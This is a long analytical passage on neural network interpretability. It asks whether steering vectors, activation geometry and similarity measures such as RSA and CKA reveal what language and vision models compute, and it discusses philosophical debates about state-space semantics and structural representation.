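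The algebra is correct, but it requires a direction that has no effect on the later layers' output. A language model has far more scores than coordinates, so such a direction need not exist. *J* also changes with the prompt, so a direction that makes no difference for a prompt about cooking might matter for one about chemistry. The vectors would be equivalent in general only if the same direction made no difference whatever the prompt.

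Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that later layers are insensitive to around 90% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. But they base this estimate on how activations vary over 200 prompts, not on *J*. With one activation per prompt, this method could find at most 200 directions of variation, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions, at least 95% would have looked unused even if the model used them. Later layers can also be highly sensitive to directions in which activations rarely vary, as with the second coordinate in the example of the diagonal.

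Their main experiment used steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and formality. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and used automatic classifiers to compare the texts produced with and without the addition. On average, the trait scores differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations for every trait and model. However, the added vector had length 1, and they don't report the length of the original. If the original was 10 units long, the addition turned it by less than 6° and made it 0.5% longer. Two vectors that similar should have similar effects whether or not the later layers ignore some directions.

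Similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect. The tables compare steered outputs only with each other, not with unsteered text, and only one plot includes a steering strength of zero. Two vectors for sentiment in Llama pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but produced similar scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this to show that very different vectors can be equivalent, but a simpler explanation is that neither changed the sentiment score much. If one had made the text clearly more positive, we would expect the other to make it less positive.

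A separate test added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. This moved the model's scores for the next token 54 to 105% as far as the original steering had. The scores should have barely moved if later layers ignored most of the added vector.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this was less than the difference between steering with *v* and steering with a random vector of the same length. In Qwen, the ratio of the two differences was between 0.67 and 0.73. But replacing *v* with a random vector removes *v* and adds a vector nearly perpendicular to it, so the total change is about √2 times as long as *v*. If the scores were equally sensitive to every direction, we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The Qwen result is therefore what we would see if every direction affected the later layers. The lower ratios in Llama, from 0.47 to 0.68, show that it is more sensitive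 to some directions than to others, but not that any direction has no effect.

Even where two steering vectors really are equivalent, the ambiguity is limited, because behaviour still determines *Jv*, the change in the scores, though not the vector *v* itself. In the four-word network, (0, 2) and (5, 2) both raise the second coordinate by 2, and the next layer's readout has weights (0, 1) in either case. This is consistent with the reply that appeals to the model's own readouts, since that reply doesn't require that only one vector can trigger a readout.

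Other interventions can also distinguish between vectors that have the same effect when we add them. Adding (0, 2) or (2, 2) to *dogs* gives the same verb. Deleting the direction of (0, 2) sets the second coordinate to zero for every word, so the next layer can no longer distinguish singular from plural. But deleting the direction of (2, 2) leaves *dogs* and *stone* where they were, because both are perpendicular to it, so their verbs don't change.

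Removing number completely requires deleting the direction that matches the next layer's weights. A vector that works both when added and when deleted is therefore better evidence about the model's readout than one that works only when added. The refusal direction that Arditi's group found passed both tests, but deleting it reduced refusals without eliminating them, so the match may be only approximate.

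## Can the same behaviour come with different geometries, and the same geometry with different behaviour?

Both are possible, and researchers have proved it for simple networks. Two networks can behave identically but have very different geometries, because later layers can compensate for changes in earlier ones. Two networks can also have identical activations at one layer but behave differently, because their later layers use those activations differently. It is less clear how often ordinary training produces such pairs. If it rarely does, geometry could still be a fair guide to what trained models compute.

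### One task, many hidden layers

Suppose the four-word network receives animacy as *x* and number as *y*, each either 1 or −1, and must output *y* to choose the verb. Its hidden layer computes (*cx*, *ay*). The output layer ignores the first coordinate and multiplies the second by *b*, where *ab* = 1, so the output is *aby* = *y* for any *c*.

We can summarise the geometry of the hidden layer in a similarity matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of inputs. Here an entry is the product of the two first coordinates plus the product of the two second coordinates. With *a* = 1, the entries for "dog" are:

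| Hidden layer | dog and dogs | dog and stone | dog and stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 (the square) | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| *c* = 3 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| *c* = 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

With *c* = 3, the activation for "dog" is similar to the one for "dogs" and very unlike the one for "stone". With *c* = 0, "dog" and "stone" have the same activation. The network picks the right verb in every case.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out all the hidden layers that such a network can have. Its networks have two layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them, so the hidden activation is *h* = *W*₁*x* and the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. As at the output of a language model, we can transform the activations by any invertible matrix *A* without changing the output, here by replacing *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹. If the columns of *H* are the hidden activations,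 the similarity matrix *H*ᵀ*H* then becomes *H*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*AH*, which is usually different unless *A* is a rotation. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, such as *cx* above, as long as *W*₂ ignores it or cancels it out.

To show how much freedom this gives, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items arranged in a tree of categories. Each item's input was a random list of 16 numbers, and its target was a list of 31 ones and zeros marking which categories it belonged to. A pea, for instance, is alive and a plant but not an animal. The hidden layer had 16 units, so the activations for all the items form a 16-by-16 table. They found weights that solve the task and make this table show an elephant when it is drawn as an image. The similarity matrix then has a clear structure that is unrelated to the tree.

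If *X* contains the inputs and *Y* the targets, then for any invertible matrix *H*, the weights *W*₁ = *HX*⁻¹ and *W*₂ = *YH*⁻¹ produce hidden activations *H* and exactly the right outputs. We can choose *H* this freely because there are no more items than input coordinates. With 1,000 items and 16 coordinates, a linear layer could not put every item wherever we liked, but it could still stretch the whole arrangement.

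### Which solutions fix the similarity matrix?

Braun and colleagues sort the solutions into four classes by what each solution minimises besides task error. Size here means the sum of squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it also minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Size of *W*₂*W*₁ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of *W*₂ | Unique |
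| Minimum weight-norm | Size of *W*₁ plus size of *W*₂ | Unique |

In the last two classes, the training data determine the similarity matrix, and only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer remain free. But the two classes generally have different matrices. On the category task, the minimum representation-norm matrix reflects the tree, so items that are closer in the tree are more similar. The minimum weight-norm matrix also reflects chance similarities among the random inputs. Assuming that training favours solutions with a small norm is therefore not enough to predict the similarity matrix, unless we also specify which norm.

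This matters for representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that compares two systems by correlating their similarity matrices. When Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among the solutions to a task, correlations that involved a least-squares solution varied unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. They also used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. The accuracy depended mainly on the classes of the two solutions and much less on whether the functions matched.

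### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Optimising a network for accuracy on new data does not favour the unique geometries, because the outputs depend only on the product *W*₂*W*₁, which many different hidden-layer representations can produce. Braun and colleagues prove that optimising for robustness to noisy inputs does not favour them either, but optimising for robustness to noisy weights does.

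The four-word network shows why. If noise shifts the input *y* by ε, the output shifts by *ab*ε = ε, whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are. Now suppose that the noise affects four weights instead: *a*, *b*, *c* and the zero weight that makes the output ignore animacy. If the noise is small and independent for each weight, with variance σ², the average squared error is about

σ²(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²)

Since *ab* = 1, this is smallest when *a* and *b* have size 1 and *c* is zero. A network that has to withstand noisy weights should therefore drop animacy from its hidden layer. With *c* = 3, its error would be 5.5 times as large.

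In the general proof, input noise adds an error proportional to the size of *W*₂*W*₁, which is the same for every hidden layer with the same product. If the noise in the two layers is scaled appropriately, weight noise adds an error proportional to the size of the hidden activations plus the size of *W*₂. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the error from weight noise, so robustness to it makes the geometry reflect the task. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods which favour small weights may have a similar effect, and that this could explain why separate systems often develop similar representations. They regard this effect as a bias of particular methods and warn against assuming it without a specific reason.

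Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so the researchers relied on simulations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted digit for every training image to stay the same. This is weaker than the linear result, because the scores behind the predictions could change, and so could the predictions for new images.

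They also edited trained networks without changing their outputs, for example by adding neurons that don't affect the output, duplicating neurons, or multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant. All three edits made the networks more sensitive to weight noise but not to input noise, as the linear theory predicts. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

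These simulations show that nonlinear networks have similar freedom, at least in a small network on an easy task. But Braun and colleagues had to construct the strange geometries. The network they simply trained from small weights had a similarity matrix that reflected the task.

### Equal features, unequal variance

Ordinary training can also produce a geometry that is a poor guide to what the network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for new lists.

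*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that computed two features, one easy and one hard. The features had equivalent roles in the last hidden layer, which only had to support a linear readout of each. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations, and the hard one for only about 5%.

The hard feature's small share of the variance doesn't mean the network relied on it less. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about either feature, for every input, by adding a suitable vector to the activations, and this didn't affect the other answer. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller vector. But when they kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network's answers about the easy feature were still always right, while those about the hard one fell to chance. A plot of those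 two directions shows two neat clusters for the easy feature and doesn't reveal the hard one. They warn that sparse autoencoders may also miss such features, because their training rewards reconstructing variance.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature first, and its share of the variance keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it.

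The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in more than one way. For example, it can compute "exactly one of *A* and *B*" as "*A* or *B*, but not both" or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*", and these need different intermediate steps. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance related to the hard feature's four inputs and also trained on that feature first, the gap disappeared. So the 5% figure leaves out some activity that may help compute the hard feature.

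The bias also varies with the architecture. In ordinary convolutional networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in images, colour accounted for the most variance and was the easiest feature to learn. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape accounted for the most variance, although these networks also learned colour first. When the networks instead answered questions about how three objects in an image were related, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both kinds. In transformers, features that the model reported earlier tended to account for more variance. These differences make the bias hard to correct for without already knowing which features a model computes.

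These biases can make RSA misleading. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on hard features even looked more similar to networks trained on easy features than to others trained on the same hard features.

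The four-word network shows how this can happen. With *c* = 3, it uses only number to choose the verb, but animacy dominates its similarity matrix. Across the six pairs of different words, the matrix correlates at 0.99 with that of a network that represents only animacy, and at −0.41 with that of a network that represents only number. RSA would therefore match it with the animacy-only network, which couldn't choose the right verb.

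### Computing on encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute with encrypted data without decrypting it, is the extreme case of this separation. A toy version handles only addition, using two-digit numbers and keeping only the last two digits of any result. To hide 12 and 30, we add the secret keys 57 and 81, which gives 69 and 11. Someone without the keys can add these to get 80. We then subtract the sum of the keys, 38, and get 42, the sum of 12 and 30. Full schemes can do any combination of additions and multiplications while keeping every intermediate result encrypted.

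A system that worked this way could carry out an orderly computation even though no simple probe could decode its activations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need to represent the features it uses in any straightforward format. But for its final output to be readable, some part of the system would have to decrypt it. In principle, someone who studied that part could find the right readout, as the reply based on the model's own later layers suggests.

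Lampinen and colleagues think practical systems stay far from this extreme. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which suggests that limits on computation push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. This is a good reason not to expect encrypted activations in a language model, but it doesn't rule out milder separations of geometry from function. Multiplying two weight matrices by *A* and *A*⁻¹ doesn't make a network slower, and neither does giving one feature ten times the variance of another.

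### Does similar geometry imply similar function?

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that similar representations imply similar function, although similar function doesn't imply similar representations. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, who say that the same representations can support different functions.

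The two papers mean different things by "function". For Braun and colleagues, a network's function is the output it produces using its own readout, *W*₂. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the answer that the other does. This depends on what an ideal readout could extract or, in the version with usable information, what readouts of a stated kind could extract. They say explicitly that the networks' own outputs need not match.

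Their proof for limited readouts shows this. Suppose a fitted map ψ turns the first network's activations into the second's exactly, so that *z*₂ = ψ(*z*₁). If *h*₂ is the second network's readout, then *h*₂(ψ(*z*₁)) = *h*₂(*z*₂), so applying ψ and then *h*₂ to the first network's activations gives the second network's answers. This step does not use the first network's own readout.

Two networks whose activations both form the original square can use them for different tasks. One might use number to choose between "runs" and "run", while the other uses animacy to choose between "who" and "what". They are functionally similar for both tasks by Almudévar and Ortega's definition, because either network's readout would work on the other's activations, but they compute different functions by Braun and colleagues' definition. Both papers are right, because identical geometry guarantees that the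 same information is available to linear readouts, but not that the networks use it in the same way.

The guarantee also requires an exact match, but similarity scores usually reflect approximate ones. Almudévar and Ortega measure representational similarity by the share of variance in one network's activations that a map from the other network's activations can reproduce. If a feature accounts for 5% of the variance, a map could lose it completely and still score 0.95. Without such a feature, the network in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment would perform at chance on half of its task.

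Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. They tested whether one network's readout worked almost as well on the other network's activations as on its own. The chance of passing this test approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1, but many pairs with low similarity also passed. They compared only networks trained on the same dataset, so they couldn't have found networks with the same geometry but different tasks. The networks were also all supervised vision models, and each comparison stayed within one broad type of architecture.

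### What similarity scores track in trained vision models

Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether large vision models with similar geometry also have similar decodable information. He trained a linear probe on each model's activations to predict how far each finger was bent in photographs of hands. For all 28 pairs among eight models, he compared the difference in the probes' scores with CKA, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely two similarity matrices agree. The rank correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

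| Pair of models | CKA | Difference in variance explained by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.033 |
| SigLIP 2 and CLIP | 0.41 | 0.008 |

The second pair shows that models with quite different geometries can support equally good probes. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence, because all eight models scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, which left little variation for CKA to predict. Shkolnikov also points out that the probes predicted only five numbers from activations with about a thousand coordinates, so many different geometries could have allowed similar accuracy. Because he fitted a new probe to each model, the study tests what information is available in the activations, not how the models themselves behave.

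Similarity matrices contain reliable information about trained models. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared 35 vision models trained on the same images, grouping them into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. With RSA, the average similarity within families exceeded the average between families by 3.95 times the typical spread of the scores, and with CKA by 3.91 times. Predicting one model's activations from another's with an unrestricted linear map separated the families less well.

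The geometry of these models therefore reflects how they were built and trained. That makes it useful for identifying models, but it can differ between models that do the same job. Wu and colleagues treat a measure's ability to separate families as a sign that it captures meaningful structure. Someone looking for shared function might prefer a measure that ignores architecture, and could count the same result against RSA.

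### Which geometries does training produce?

The elephants show what is possible, but a critic can reply that nobody would get one by training a network in the usual way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two very different networks that behave the same way but were found by different search processes. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single image shows its behaviour on every input. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy that image, and the two skulls look identical.

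In the evolved network, many neurons have left-right symmetrical patterns, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the patterns are disorderly and become symmetrical only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the image.

The difference is unlikely to arise merely because the copy has the same features along different axes. Kumar and colleagues tested this by also looking at the copy's directions of greatest variance and changing its weights in random directions, and the copy remained disorderly.

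This is still a toy example, and the two networks were produced in very different ways. The evolved one grew gradually from smaller networks, and people chose which versions survived. Random mutations also changed its weights, so lineages whose images were ruined by small weight changes may have died out. That would resemble the pressure from weight noise in Braun and colleagues' theory, although neither paper tests this explanation.

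Roeder and colleagues proved that if two language models make exactly equal predictions, their final activations are the same up to a linear map. Nielsen and Marconato (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly equal predictions are not enough to make representations similar if closeness is measured by KL divergence. Two models can both be arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions and still have dissimilar representations. They observed something similar in trained image classifiers. They also define a stricter distance between predictions for which closeness does imply similar representations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks made predictions that were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

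The best theoretical case that training narrows the choice concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue that the noise in these updates favours some solutions over others that are equally accurate. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain the proof for deep linear networks. With a small learning rate, SGD approximately minimises

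average loss + learning rate × average squared size of the gradient

In the four-word network, let *r* be the difference between the output and its target for one example. For the same four weights as before, the squared size of the gradient is 4*r*²(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²). Weight noise gave the same expression with a different constant, so SGD should also make *a* and *b* equal in size and shrink *c* to zero. Ziyin and Chuang prove that all layers of all such networks end up with the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth. This happens even though almost all the solutions with equally low loss have other geometries.

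The proof requires noise in the targets, because without it *r* would be zero at every perfect solution and SGD would not favour one over another. The noise must also be unrelated to the input. Ziyin and Chuang note that real errors often depend on the input, in which case the result fails. Weight decay, a common method of keeping weights small, pushes training towards a different balance. Ziyin and Chuang count at least six ways to break the result, so it is better evidence that training influences geometry than that large models all reach the same geometry.

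The geometry of a trained network can depend on more than its task. In the experiments on easy and hard features, Lampinen and colleagues found that it also depended on the order in which a network learned the two features, even when the networks ended up equally accurate. Training can therefore narrow the range of geometries without making the resulting geometry a guide to function, since that geometry partly reflects what the network happened to learn first.

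## Can relations among activations fix concepts without a chosen readout?

The readouts discussed so far turn one activation at a time into a verdict or a value. We could instead use the relations among many activations. On this view, an activation stands for Tuesday because of its distances from the activations for the other days, much as we could recognise a city on an unlabelled map from its distances to other cities. If every concept had a unique place in the pattern, nobody would need to choose a readout. The approach works better than one might expect, but someone still has to decide which relations count, and we need a labelled map for comparison to recognise the city.

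### Concepts as positions

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the closer together two activations lie, the more similar they are in meaning, a view known as state-space semantics. In one of his illustrations, every face a person can recognise has a position in a space whose dimensions are features such as the width of the nose. He draws three dimensions but thinks the real space probably has at least twenty. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) credit the proposal with explaining why people tend to agree about which things are similar, and why they identify a word faster just after a related one.

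In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that two concepts can have the same position only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same. One network might put "dog" at (1, 1) because dogs are animate and the word is singular. Another might put "gold" at (1, 1) because gold is heavy and shiny. We can't interpret the matching coordinates without knowing what the axes stand for, and comparing the axes again requires us to say when two things have the same meaning.

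Laakso and Cottrell replied that we can ignore the axes and compare distances:

1. Give both networks the same *m* inputs and record their hidden activations.
2. In each network, compute the distance between every pair of activations, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The result stays the same if we rotate, shift or uniformly rescale either space, and the networks can have different numbers of neurons.

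Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four encodings, which they compare to the sense organs of different species. Three encodings recorded the strength of the light at 12 wavelengths, in different formats. The fourth numbered the samples from 1 to 627, which still gave some information about colour because the list was sorted by colour.

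Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same encoding, above 0.8 between those that used different wavelength encodings, and somewhat lower with networks that used the numbered encoding. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with others that used the same encoding. Their correlation with their own inputs was only 0.23 or 0.33, depending on the encoding, so they had not simply copied the arrangement of the inputs.

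The agreement between "species" is less secure than this suggests. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks with the wavelength encoding and those with the numbered encoding was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels. Any two networks that form five tight clusters will agree to some extent, whatever else they represent, because distances are short within clusters and longer between them.

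The method answers the objection about axes. But in the first step, the experimenter already knows which activations in the two networks correspond, because the same colour sample produced each pair. So we can learn that two networks arrange known inputs in the same way, but not what an unlabelled arrangement is about.

### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that Churchland has confused neural space, in which each dimension is the activity of one neuron, with semantic space, in which each dimension is a property, such as hardness. A method for comparing brains with different numbers of neurons is therefore not enough to compare meanings.

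They give the example of two people's concepts of a rock. One person's concept is a position on three scales: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. The other person's concept has the same position on all three, but that person also has a scale for animacy and rates rocks above turtles on it. The two concepts match on every shared scale, yet they hardly seem similar.

This is a good objection to Churchland's proposal to compare two spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell, who compare all the distances. If two things are *d* apart on the shared scales and differ by *a* in animacy, they are √(*d*² + *a*²) apart in your space. You and I would disagree about how far rocks are from turtles and tables, so the correlation between our distances would fall.

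Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives the dimensions their meanings, which is harder to answer. If their meanings also came from positions in a space, that space would have dimensions that also needed meanings, and so on without end. By 1998 Churchland had a different answer. Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) quotes him as saying that an activation's content depends on its position relative to other contentful points and on its causal relations to features of the environment. Fodor and Lepore ask why we would then still need the positions. If a causal connection to red things can make a dimension represent red, a causal connection to dogs should be able to make an activation represent dogs.

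Shea gives positions a smaller role, treating each cluster of activations as a distinct vehicle. A cluster's content comes from the properties its inputs share that matter for the network's task. An extra neuron need not add a new semantic dimension, because networks of different sizes can form the same clusters.

On this account, matching distances are good evidence of matching contents if two networks learned the same task from the same inputs. Different distances don't show that the contents differ, because two networks could have the same clusters in different places. Shea's theory plausibly saves much of Churchland's proposal, but the content comes from the inputs and the task, which are not part of the geometry.

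### Newman's objection

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem for purely structural descriptions. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. For Newman, two systems have the same structure if we can pair up their members so that a relation holds in one exactly when a corresponding relation holds in the other. Suppose that A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A and C are strangers, and so are B and D. These acquaintances have the same structure as four dots on a circle, each joined to its neighbours.

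Newman pointed out that any four things have a circular structure under some relation, because we can define a relation by listing the pairs it holds between. So if we say that some relation gives four things a circular structure, we are saying only that there are four of them. Likewise, we can list seven pairs that link the activations for seven unrelated words, such as "anvil" and "soup", in a ring. The relation defined by that list has the same structure as the order of the days of the week.

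The usual reply is that only some relations count. We might exclude "fictitious" relations, whose pairs have nothing in common except being listed together. Newman answered that this excludes too little. Suppose we name four events *a*, α, β and γ, and want a relation that links *a* to each of the others but not the others to one another. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it doesn't depend on a list. We would have to exclude relations like this as trivial and keep the important ones, but Russell's view gave no way to judge the importance of relations among things nobody can perceive.

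We are in a better position with activations, because we can measure them. The claim that seven activations form a ring under Euclidean distance could easily be false. Newman accepted that statements about structure can be informative when they name a definite relation. But Euclidean distance is only one of the relations we could name, and at some points in a network we can stretch the space, changing the distances, without changing what the model does. Choosing a relation plays the same part in the argument as choosing a readout.

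In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis defends Russell by arguing that Newman failed to show that structural claims are uninformative. Votsis also draws on Quine to suggest that such claims may be the most we can hope for. Even if Votsis is right, an informative description can still fit several sets of concepts.

Many philosophers hold that only the relations a system exploits count. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) explains this with place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that are most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly. According to several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal, so the rat succeeds because the pattern of connections matches the layout of the places.

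Williams thinks a match means little without evidence that the model uses it. In a 2021 study, for example, language models had learned only from text, yet their arrangement of colour words modestly matched how people perceive colours. That could be a coincidence, or it could arise because the models track how people use colour words, which reflects how the colours look.

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, are more optimistic about basing content on structural similarity, but they also require more than a match. In their account, a system must use the information to prepare for action and be able to check it for consistency against other sources. They say comparing similarity matrices cannot fully characterise such a system. If only exploited relations count, we have to study what later layers do with the activations, so this reply depends on the model's own readouts.

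### Which point is Monday?

Even if everyone agrees that distance is the relation that counts, symmetry can prevent the distances from identifying a concept. For example, seven activations, one for each day of the week, might be evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Each day is then 0.87 from its neighbours, 1.56 from the days two steps away, and 1.95 from the days three steps away.

There are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign the days to the points. If the distances have to follow the order of the week, only 14 remain. We can choose any of the seven points as Monday and either of its neighbours as Tuesday, which fixes the rest. These 14 assignments differ from one another only by rotations and reflections of the circle.

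The distances have therefore ruled out 99.7% of the assignments. But each point is Monday in exactly 2 of the remaining 14, so we know no more about which point is Monday than when we started. Once someone tells us which points are Monday and Tuesday, we can work out the other five.

The square of words has the same problem. There are 24 ways to assign the four words to its corners, and 8 of them preserve all the distances. One of these 8 assignments swaps "dogs" with "stone" and leaves the other two words in place, which exchanges animacy and number. If we shorten two opposite sides to make a rectangle, only 4 assignments preserve the distances. We can then tell the two dimensions apart if we know which one should be shorter, but we still can't tell which end is animate or which is singular.

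Irregular spacing can rule out the wrong assignments. Suppose Saturday and Sunday are slightly closer together than the other neighbouring days, and everything else is symmetrical around them. Two assignments still fit, the right one and its mirror image, which swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday, and Thursday with Tuesday. If the gap between Sunday and Monday is also a little wider than the gap between Friday and Saturday, only the right assignment fits.

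Uneven spacing between the points can show which point stands for which day only if we already know how the days should be spaced. We could learn that from people's judgements or from another model whose points someone has labelled. The unevenness also has to be larger than the usual differences between models. And we have to know that the points stand for days, since the seven notes of a musical scale also form a cycle.

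In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported circles like this one for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Their interventions suggest that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

That use only partly narrows the choice. If we know that a certain step around the circle means "two days later", we know which direction is forwards and can discard the 7 mirror images. The 7 rotations remain, because adding two days is the same step wherever we start. Later layers finally distinguish Monday through a readout, by turning one particular point into the word "Monday".

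### Recognising digits from a table of similarities

Handwritten digits have less regular relations than days, so they are a better case for the relational view. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained small networks on MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Each network has ten output neurons, one for each digit, and each neuron has 50 weights connecting it to the previous layer. Lässig shuffled the neurons and tested whether the relations among them, measured as cosines between their weight vectors, reveal which digit each one stands for. The experiment is therefore about the geometry of weights, not activations.

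Lässig averaged the tables of cosines from five networks whose neurons were in a known order. For each of ten new networks, a program then tried all 3,628,800 possible orders and chose the one whose table was closest to the average. In a second method, a transformer was trained on 800 labelled networks to predict the digit for a given neuron. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| How the digit networks were trained | Correct digits, matching to the average table | Correct digits, trained transformer |
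|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 12% | 10% |
| Standard training | 38% | 25% |
| Training with dropout | 100% | 75% |

In the dropout networks, the right order fitted the average table much better than any other, while in the standard networks many wrong orders fitted almost as well as the right one. Dropout made almost no difference to how well the networks recognised digits. Lässig suggests that dropout prevents a network from relying on single neurons, so that output neurons for similar digits have to share features.

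The symmetry problem appears here too. When Lässig used only two of the ten neurons, matching was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Two neurons have only one cosine between them, and it stays the same if we swap them. Each added neuron brings more relations, and performance relative to chance rose steadily with the number of neurons.

The average table seems to meet the definition of a readout, because a researcher built it from labelled examples and, together with the matching rule, it turns a network's weights into labels. Lässig replies that the method discovers structure instead of imposing it. The same table works for new networks, including ones with different hidden layers, whereas a file format such as JPEG is an arbitrary convention.

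The reply is partly right. The method fits nothing to the network it tests, and it could have failed, as it mostly did with standard training. Its success with dropout networks shows that the digits have a stable and distinctive pattern of relations in those networks. But the names of the digits come from the five labelled networks. If we had swapped the labels "3" and "8" in the average table, the matches would have been just as close, and the method would have labelled every 3 as an 8.

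The method would also give misleading results on scrambled images. These networks are fully connected, so they have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If we rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, the networks would learn equally well, and their output weights would follow the same statistical pattern. The method would then label a neuron "3" even though it responds to a scatter of dots nobody would recognise as a 3. The relations identify a category's role within a set of categories, and categories from different sets of images can have the same roles.

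Lässig acknowledges that the measurements assume a context, which includes the kind of network, the dataset and what the experimenter wants to decode. But Lässig thinks a decoder trained on many kinds of network might infer the context from the structure. The evidence is a decoder that distinguished networks trained on digits from networks trained on pictures of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. That decoder only had to choose between two datasets covered in its training. Identifying a dataset without a list of candidates would be much harder, and structure alone could not distinguish the scrambled digits from the ordinary ones.

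Lässig also tried to predict how far each input neuron's pixel is from the centre of the image, using the weights that lead out of the neuron. A decoder accounted for 84% of the variation in this distance in standard networks and 70% in dropout networks, so dropout made the relations less informative here. The distance stays the same when we rotate or reflect the image, so the experiment doesn't test whether the relations can distinguish left from right.

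### Matching models with and without known pairs

A stricter test is to match two models without telling the method which items correspond. In 2018 Alexis Conneau and colleagues did this for word vectors in different languages. They learned a rotation that made one language's vectors hard to distinguish from the other's, and used it to translate words without a bilingual dictionary. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate between different models' text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) without examples of the same text embedded by both models.

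In the same year, Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried to match vision and language blindly. They compared distances among images with distances among words and searched for the pairing that made them agree best. This worked for many sets of categories, though they also developed a way to select sets likely to have a clear match.

These results are the best evidence for the relational view, because they suggest that the patterns are irregular enough to rule out many matches that would otherwise fit equally well. But a matching procedure always returns some best match, so researchers still need known pairs to check whether it is right. Even a correct match only translates between the two spaces, so if we understand neither, it doesn't tell us what either is about.

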